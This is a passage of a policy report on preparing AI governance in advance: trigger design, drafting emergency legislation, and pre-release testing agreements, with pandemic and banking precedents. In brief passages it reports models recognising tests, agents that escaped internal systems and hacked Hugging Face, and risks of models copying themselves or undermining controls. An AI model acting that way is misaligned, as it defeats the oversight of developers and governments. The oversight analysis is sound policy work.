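The tests may miss the ability, which adds to the detection delay. If the prepared government in the first invented example repeats its tests every three months, and each round has a 50% chance of missing the ability, its chance of acting on time falls from 75% to about 59%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the rounds are independent, when a model that can recognise one test will probably recognise the next.

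Testing more often with the same methods is only a partial remedy. Another is to set the threshold below the dangerous level, so that a late detection still leaves some time to act. A third is to trigger action when the developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the standard that several companies applied to biological weapons in 2025. This will produce more false alarms, but it prevents a developer from avoiding the trigger because its tests are weak.

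### The influenza vaccine contracts of 2009

In 2009, the British government used a shelf-ready policy whose trigger was based on the wrong variable. Worried about bird flu, it had signed "sleeping contracts" for a pandemic vaccine with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter Healthcare in July 2007. According to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response, the contracts took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared Phase 6, its highest level of pandemic alert.

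Phase 6 depended on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. It required sustained outbreaks in more than one of the WHO's regions of the world.

Laboratories confirmed a new H1N1 "swine flu" virus in Mexico and the United States on 23 April 2009. The WHO declared a pandemic (Phase 6) 49 days later, on 11 June, and vaccination in Britain began 132 days after that, on 21 October. Most of those 132 days were unavoidable, because a new influenza vaccine takes about four to six months to make. The first wave of infections passed before the vaccine arrived, but this was still the first pandemic in which Britain had a matching vaccine while the virus was causing disease. About 70% of the 457 known British deaths came after the end of October.

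The trigger, the WHO's declaration of Phase 6, came 34 days after the government's own advisers recommended on 8 May that it order vaccine at once. Ministers agreed to order without waiting for Phase 6, but officials were still negotiating when the WHO declared it, so they never bought any vaccine through the early order.

Phase 6 also didn't help ministers decide how much to buy. The contracts allowed anything from 30 million doses to 132 million, which was enough to vaccinate everyone twice. By mid-May the disease looked mild, but the data were incomplete and the virus could have changed. Ministers chose to cover the whole population. In October, trials showed that one dose was enough.

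By then the government could not easily cancel its vaccine order from GlaxoSmithKline, which, unlike Baxter, had not accepted a break clause in 2009. The order was for 90 million doses, including 30 million in case production fell short, and in April 2010 the government negotiated a deal to take just under 35 million. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that people in priority groups in England had received about 4.88 million doses and that the Department of Health still held just over 20 million. Preparations for a pandemic had cost £655 million and the response another £587 million, though these totals also include antiviral drugs, face masks and a telephone service. Hine's team could not reveal how much break clauses would have saved, because the contracts were commercially confidential.

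Hine did not criticise ministers for buying so much. A severe virus would have created intense pressure for more vaccine, and she agreed with those who saw the purchase as insurance. She also considered such contracts valuable. The UK Vaccine Industry Group's *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* makes the same point, saying that the contracts avoided complex negotiations at a time of intense pressure. The manufacturers had an interest in saying so, but the government's experience with family doctors supports them. It had no sleeping contract with the doctors who would give the injections, and talks about vaccinating young children produced no national deal. Some of the people Hine interviewed thought that this had slowed the programme.

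She recommended better ways to measure severity early in a pandemic, and more flexible triggers than the WHO's phases. She also recommended that scientists work out vaccination strategies for mild and severe viruses in advance, and that future contracts let the government change the quantity of vaccine it buys.

Spread was a reasonable signal for starting production, because nobody could measure severity reliably in June and a government that waited for good data would have started too late. But the contracts also needed a second decision point, tied to severity, at which ministers could reduce the order. An AI policy can have the same two stages. A worrying test result could put staff and legal orders on standby, and evidence that attackers can use the capability in practice could bring the restrictions into force.

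### False alarms and missed alarms

The 2009 pandemic was a false alarm about severity, and a useful trigger will produce some false alarms. A government that only wants the lowest expected loss should act when

probability of danger × loss avoided > cost of acting

The strict rule in the earlier invented example cost 10 and reduced the loss from 100 to 20, so it avoided 80. Acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 12.5% (10 / 80). At that probability, the government would break even by acting on every alarm, even though seven in eight would be false.

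A cheap first stage makes it worthwhile to act at a much lower probability of danger. Suppose it costs 1 to hold the measure ready until better evidence shows whether the danger is real, and the government pays the other 10 only if it is. The government then gains 70 in the dangerous case, so the first stage is worthwhile at any probability above about 1.4% (1 / 70). If the better evidence doesn't arrive in time, however, the second stage only adds to the decision delay.

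The formula leaves out how one alarm affects the next. *The coordination gap* notes that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. After several false alarms, a minister may ignore a real one, which in effect restores the decision delay the trigger was meant to remove.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. The victims of a missed alarm are visible, but nobody can count the products and research projects that a false alarm prevented. This warning is a good reason to estimate the harm from a false alarm before setting the threshold, and to publish the estimate. It doesn't justify waiting for certainty, because on most plausible estimates a missed catastrophe does far more harm than one unnecessary restriction.

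### Automatic triggers and human decisions

An automatic trigger removes the decision delay. In the first invented example, this would shorten the prepared response from 5 months to 4, which would not change its chance of being on time. That assumes officials would otherwise decide within a month. Automation would help a great deal if they would take nine months, or if the warning lasted only hours.

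Political pressure strengthens the case for automation. When a trigger goes off, the developer will have a valuable product to release and a strong incentive to argue that the test was flawed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tripwires that automatically set off a response, because thresholds are difficult to define in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to challenge them for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

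The last observation can support either side. Those milestones changed little partly because no government had promised to act when AI reached them. The point about circumstances is stronger, as the vaccine contracts show. If Phase 6 had automatically committed Britain to buying all 132 million doses, ministers could not have bought fewer, even with clear evidence that the virus was mild.

Rushed human decisions are also risky. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A government can avoid some of this risk by doing most of the thinking in advance, so that officials only have to judge whether the situation is the one they planned for.

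Whether a measure should start automatically depends on how easily the government can undo it. Extra testing or a short delay to a release can start automatically, because a mistake would do little harm. An order to shut down a widely used system should need a named official's approval. Measures between these extremes could take effect by default unless a named official stops them within, say, 14 days and publishes the reasons. Opponents of a measure would then no longer benefit from delay.

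Officials also need a condition for ending the policy. Hine reports support for a sleeping contract with family doctors that would specify when a vaccination programme begins and ends. Setting an end condition in an AI policy would limit the harm from a false alarm, so officials would have less reason to hesitate when the trigger is met.

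## Drafting legislation before it is needed

An official can respond to a trigger only with powers that the law already grants. If the response needs a new statute, the legislature's deliberations add to the decision delay. A government can shorten that delay by writing the statute in advance and keeping it until legislators are willing to pass it. Britain did this before Covid-19, and the US Treasury did something less thorough before the 2008 banking crisis.

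### What a ready bill contains

Two American texts illustrate the choices that drafters of an emergency bill would have to make, though neither is an emergency bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In July they turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

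Definitions need attention first because they go out of date fastest. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, so nobody has to test a model to know whether the law applies. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The bill requires an official to review the threshold at least every two years but only allows them to raise it. If a dangerous model needed less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could bring it within the law.

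A bill can define the models it covers by what they can do instead of by a computing threshold. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act does this, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Such a definition lasts longer, but it depends on tests that can miss a capability. A ready bill could use a computing threshold as the default and include a power to add any model that shows a listed capability.

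The bill also needs to name a responsible body and fund it. The Great American AI Act would put the government's testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), in charge. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists authorised funding of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, and permission to pay experts above the normal federal scale. The $100 million is roughly seven to ten times the centre's present budget. However, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote the money separately. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the act would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

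The summary lists fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders to make developers comply, but no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. A separate Senate draft would include that power, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A bill that authorizes orders against AI developers needs an appeals procedure that specifies who can challenge an order, in which court, and whether the order stays in force during the case. If suing automatically suspends an order, a developer with a valuable product will sue. If nobody can appeal, legislators who might have supported the bill have good reason to oppose it.

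Drafters also have to choose an expiry date. In the Great American AI Act, the rules on outside audits and the limits on state law both end after three years unless Congress renews them.

Finally, the bill needs a legislator who will introduce it, a committee that will approve it and leaders who will find time for a vote. In the United States, a bill also lapses if Congress does not pass it before that Congress's two-year term ends. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

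Even a bill that passes quickly can take a long time to work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue its main regulations, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. In the previous section's invented example, the warning is equally likely to be 2, 6, 12 or 24 months. If the government took two months to detect the danger and one month to pass the bill, the frameworks would not be due until month 15, which is soon enough only if the warning is 24 months. Officials can avoid much of this delay by drafting the regulations alongside the bill and making the urgent parts take effect as soon as it is signed.

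### Britain's pandemic bill

After an exercise in 2016, British officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill but did not publish it. When Covid-19 arrived, they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Bill, which the government introduced on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons dealt with every stage on 23 March and passed the bill without a recorded vote. The Lords finished on 25 March, and the act, which had 102 sections and 29 schedules, became law that day, six days after the bill was introduced.

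The draft saved the most time on problems that flu planners had foreseen. The act let regulators register retired nurses and other health workers quickly, relaxed the rules for registering deaths, and eased councils' legal duties to provide social care. These changes affected many older statutes, so lawyers had to trace the consequences of each change and departments had to agree on them, often with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A team starting from nothing in February 2020 would have struggled to finish by 19 March, though nobody can say exactly how many weeks the draft saved.

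The draft was much less useful for what the planners had not foreseen. They had prepared for a virus that would spread through most of the population, leaving the state to cope with staff shortages and many deaths, but had not planned a national lockdown. When ministers ordered people in England to stay at home, they used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 instead. They made the regulations on 26 March, the day after the Coronavirus Act passed, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Ministers also had to add protection against eviction for tenants while the bill was before Parliament.

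Ministers imposed the most severe restrictions of the pandemic under the broad powers of an old law, the 1984 Act, while the new law mainly dealt with related matters. This is an argument for drafting powers broadly, although that breadth also let ministers confine a whole country to its homes more than five weeks before MPs discussed the rules.

MPs had four days to read the Coronavirus Bill and one day to debate it. Its temporary powers were set to expire after two years, and the government also conceded a Commons vote every six months on whether they should continue. But MPs had to keep or reject those powers as a package.

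Some of the powers proved unnecessary. One would have let a single doctor, instead of two, recommend detaining a patient under mental health law, and ministers never brought it into force in England. Other powers confused the people who had to apply them. The act let police detain people who might be infectious, but officers used that power against people who had merely broken lockdown rules. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 prosecutions under the act and found that all of them were wrong.

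More time for debate might not have prevented those errors, since they came partly from two new sets of rules arriving in the same week. But the draft had existed well before the emergency. If ministers had published it then, a parliamentary committee could have spent months examining the powers over detention and mental health, and MPs could have used their one day of debate for whatever was new.

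### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, US Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote "Break the Glass", a short plan for rescuing the banks. In their main option, the government would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, mostly through auctions. They also considered insuring those assets, refinancing home loans, and buying shares in the banks directly.

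The memo compared options but contained no draft law. The Treasury did not ask Congress for any of these powers that spring, because officials saw no chance of getting them before a crisis was obvious to everyone.

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. This was the first option in a Treasury memo written five months earlier, but the Treasury still had no bill that Congress could pass. The proposal barred every court from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions and included almost no oversight. Congressional negotiators expanded it to about 110 pages, and on 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the expanded bill by 228 votes to 205.

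The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits, left the rescue plan largely unchanged, and passed the bill on 1 October. The House passed it two days later by 263 votes to 171, with 58 more votes in favour than four days earlier, and President Bush signed it that afternoon. The fall in the markets and the added benefits for constituents had changed more minds than redrafting the rescue plan had.

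| Option in the memo | Place in the rejected bill and the law | What the Treasury then did |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mortgage-related assets | The central purpose of both | Abandoned the original plan in November 2008, then tried a smaller scheme with private investors in 2009 |
| Insure those assets | A required programme | Used it for Citigroup |
| Refinance home loans | No mass refinancing, but duties to help borrowers avoid foreclosure | Ran separate programmes for homeowners from 2009 |
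| Buy shares in banks | Possible under a broad definition of "troubled assets" | Announced $250 billion for this on 14 October 2008 |

The Treasury switched to buying shares just 11 days after the law passed, because auctions would have taken weeks to organise and banks needed capital at once. The law allowed the switch because it let the secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, buy any financial instrument if doing so was necessary for financial stability. Without that clause, the Treasury would have had to go back to Congress in the middle of the panic.

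Many members of Congress felt misled because they had voted for a plan to buy mortgages. But they had also limited the broad power they granted. They released the money in stages, created a special inspector general, restored court review, and ended the power to buy assets after two years at most. An AI bill that lets officials choose between, say, extra testing and a delayed release will need similar limits, which drafters could negotiate at leisure instead of over a weekend.

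### Where AI drafting stands

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan to make information sharing and dangerous-capability testing compulsory. The government would use the plan if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate, which CNAS expects because companies will have more to lose from openness as the technology advances. CNAS also wants contingency plans for particular AI risks, so that policy can change faster.

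This comes close to a shelf-ready policy, but "prove inadequate" is too vague to serve as a trigger. A company could miss a testing deadline or refuse access to a model, and officials could still argue for months about whether the voluntary system had failed. A usable version would name the events that trigger the policy. The White House has so far relied on a voluntary system. King & Spalding explain that under Executive Order 14409, companies may offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

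A column in The Progressive, by a student who had interviewed AI safety researchers, calls for legislation "on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as it became politically possible. It also calls for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. Legislators can keep a bill ready without agreeing to it, but establishing a standing power requires a majority now.

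*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows how hard it is to draft AI legislation before it is needed. Its 269 pages cover much more than safety, from school grants to research on liquid cooling, but most of the trouble has come from one page, Section 121, which would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI after its release. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

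It is unclear how much state law the bill would displace. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a document from Trahan's office that names a Californian law on training data as one the bill would displace. The document also calls the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", a word that has no separate meaning in the bill. But the Washington Examiner reported that the new Illinois law would survive. If the bill had passed in a crisis, developers and state officials would have had to ask the courts which safety rules still applied.

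Critics could also object to what states would get in return. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year, but someone harmed by a model could sue its auditor only if the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Mollenkamp that the bill turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". The leaders of two trade unions gave the draft a "hard no", and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called overriding state law a "non-starter".

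The sponsors revised the text, and on 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The changes won over some critics, including Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation. Purser had concerns about the first draft but, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, praised the new one for its narrower limits on state law and its strong auditing. The new bill also fixes a weakness in California's incident reporting by counting loss of control or the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured.

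On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, adds that two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

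Cruz's objection shows that the bill lacked unanimous support, but it may have had a majority, since the Senate never voted on it. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary debate, but that would take up scarce time, and a determined opponent can usually force supporters to find 60 votes out of 100.

| Proposal | What exists | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS plan for compulsory testing | A recommendation from November 2025 | The White House relies on voluntary testing |
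| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft from June 2026 | Sponsors carried its safety rules over into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | A House bill, introduced in July 2026 | No vote by the full House as of mid-September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | A Senate bill | Blocked on 29 September; Warner promised to keep pushing |
| Bipartisan Senate framework | A draft under negotiation | Talks had stalled by 29 September |

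### Whether drafting is the bottleneck

Congress had many AI bills in 2026 but was slow to act on them, which casts doubt on the assumption that legislators would move faster if they had a text ready. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senators had bills to ban superintelligence, regulate AI safety and require a "kill switch", but Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the inaction to disagreement among members and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

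The history of the Great American AI Act gives a rough idea of which stages of preparing a bill take the most time. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state law. Trahan has written that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, motivated her to support the bill. Months of negotiation followed or overlapped with Obernolte's search. The sponsors took only seven weeks to get from the published draft to the FRONTIER Act.

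Drafting a bill and finding votes for it overlap, because sponsors win votes partly by changing the text. The narrower limits on state law, for example, are both better drafting and a political concession. A skilled lawyer who started earlier could therefore not have saved all seven weeks.

In the previous section's invented example, an unprepared government took 2 months to detect the danger, 9 to decide and 3 to act. To see how much each kind of work matters, suppose the government spent 2 of those 9 months writing a bill and 7 finding the votes.

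| Change | Total months | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 25% |
| Bill already written | 12 | 50% |
| Votes found in one month | 8 | 50% |
| Both | 6 | 75% |

On these numbers, having a bill already written barely helps, because a one-month delay would cancel the gain. Finding the votes quickly saves three times as many months as having the bill written. The government needs both a written bill and quick votes to make use of a six-month warning.

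A crisis can suddenly produce the votes to pass a law, as it did in Britain in 2020 and in the US House in October 2008. Legislators then tend to pass whatever text is available, so drafting an emergency AI law now may improve its quality more than its speed. To improve both, sponsors have to use the time before a crisis to settle the disputes that would lose votes. In the United States, those disputes are mainly about state law. One compromise would be to suspend a state's safety rules only when the matching federal duties take effect. If a bill instead suspended state rules on signature but gave developers a year to comply with federal ones, the public would have less protection during that year, despite having asked for more.

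### Laws rushed through in a crisis

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and police powers, is the best-known American cautionary example of an emergency law. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could move so fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted several of the powers for years and had failed to get them in calmer times.

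Anyone can draft legislation in advance, and whoever has a finished text has an advantage when legislators are frightened and short of time. An agency can keep a list of powers it has always wanted, and an AI company can keep a bill that overrides state law and requires little of AI companies in return.

Groups with less influence can prepare too. In *The Honorable John Thune* (2026), an open letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations set out their minimum terms for a federal AI law: binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. A legislator with a few days to decide on an emergency bill can at least check it against that list. But letting states go further conflicts with the bargain that made the Obernolte–Trahan bill possible, so the letter also makes a deal harder.

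Haste also produces simpler mistakes, and the AI bills contain some even though nobody wrote them in an emergency. The Great American AI Act's clause on suing auditors refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person, wording evidently borrowed from a law about vaccines and other medical products. Another clause lets an auditor refer violations to the attorney general "on the Director's own initiative", which makes sense only if the drafters meant the director to make the referral. The FRONTIER Act sets its computing threshold in a numbered paragraph, but its clause on changing the threshold cites a lettered subsection that does not exist.

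Courts can usually work around errors like these, but the errors matter more in a law that officials may have to enforce within hours against a company with excellent lawyers. Readers can find them with little effort if the sponsors publish the text early. Committees could also hold hearings on a shelf-ready bill every year or two and keep a public list of the points they have settled. Then, if a crisis leaves only one day for debate, members can spend it on the changes since the last hearing and on whether the bill's powers suit the emergency.

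## Negotiating access for testing before a dangerous model exists

Until a law makes testing compulsory, officials can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The European Commission gained the legal power to test models in August 2026, but British and American testers still rely on agreements with developers. A government that opens talks only after a company has built a dangerous model will have to negotiate under the time pressure of a planned launch. Terms are easier to settle beforehand, when neither side knows which model will be dangerous or who will build it.

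### What an agreement has to settle

A usable agreement answers at least seven questions:

1. Which models does it cover? An agreement limited to models meant for the public leaves out those that a company keeps for its own staff, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a developer's internal systems.
2. How early do testers get access? They could start with an early version during training, or with the finished model a few weeks before release.
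3. Are the safeguards on or off, or do testers get both versions?
4. Where does the testing take place? Testers can use secret intelligence about real attacks only in a classified facility, while a company may refuse to let its most sensitive models leave its own premises.
5. How long does it last, and how much computing power do the testers get?
6. Who can publish the results, and what can the developer remove first?
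7. What happens if testers find something dangerous? The agreement can oblige the developer to fix the problem, delay the release or inform a particular official, or it can leave everything to the developer.

Until recently, outside testers often got a model only shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished version could not have caught it. A model in internal use could also start running unauthorised copies of itself, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before its release. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs the model, and testers cannot check those by testing the model alone. Apollo Research evaluates models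 and wanted to work inside the companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

### The American agreements

NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Such memoranda usually record what both sides intend and give neither a right to sue.

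After the change of president, the Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to match its own priorities, and they continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

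That is a good record for agreements that are probably unenforceable. When models with serious hacking abilities appeared in the spring of 2026, the centre already had working relationships with several leading developers. But neither announcement mentions a minimum testing time, a right for the centre to publish, or a duty to act on a bad result. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

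President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a separate channel for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified testing process. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) puts the government's access period at up to 30 days, so a company could offer one week and still take part.

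The order expressly creates no licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, calls this voluntary version "a workable starting point" and describes it as a scaled-back form of an earlier draft. Trump had been due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns.

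Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. A company that was not invited would have to decide whether to volunteer without seeing the terms.

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They argued that a process known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the rules while it is writing its own. The signatories included Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which rarely agree about regulation. All the signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. Secret test questions are useful because a developer cannot train its model on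 them. There is much less reason to hide how long testing lasts or what officials do with the results, and if the threshold is secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

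- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month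 before the deadline for the standards they will audit against.

The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither of NIST's announcements includes them.

None of these arrangements is known to let a federal official stop a release. The government can ask for a model, test it and warn the developer, who then decides whether to release it. Audit findings go to the developer's own board. The public can read the accord and the order, but not the August framework or the classified tests.

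### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute also depends on developers' goodwill. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access. Cooperation has since improved, as the institute's access to Mythos showed, but the government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding.

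The institute has been better than its American counterpart at publishing its findings. Publication matters more for a tester that cannot give developers orders, because public embarrassment is one of its few ways to pressure them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Companies have recently begun letting outside researchers work inside them, so these researchers see training and internal use that government testers don't. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October 2026, after a series of incidents with escaped agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a team from METR would have "employee-like access".

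Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Sizov (2026), who reported the terms for a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, but it cannot reveal the removed information.

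The comparison with banking is only partly right. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic also invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

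Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report and may be able to act on it, because OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

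The public report will leave out more, because OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which are the models Apollo Research worries about most.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people working inside OpenAI for four months will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the team's publication terms. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The team can also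 tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Models that developers choose to share, without details of their training | Publishes selected results and keeps much of its research private |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot block a report but can remove information in preset categories |
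| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on which employees they can talk to | Two reports, with redactions on request and a rule that OpenAI must confirm what only employees have told them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, with redactions on request and nothing about internal-only models |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. This may make staff reluctant to raise problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak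 to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. This research may make the models safer, but a government should not count it as independent oversight.

Even so, OpenAI's terms have improved in a year. The contracts extracted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the two restrictions. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that the programme is welcome because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but that it is not what Altman promised.

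### Vaccine makers that signed before the pandemic

The World Health Organization has persuaded companies to accept a more demanding kind of advance agreement that specifies quantities. Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The objection proved sound in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries had reserved much of the world's vaccine production through contracts like Britain's and the WHO had to ask for donations. It eventually delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries, but the first shipments did not leave until January 2010.

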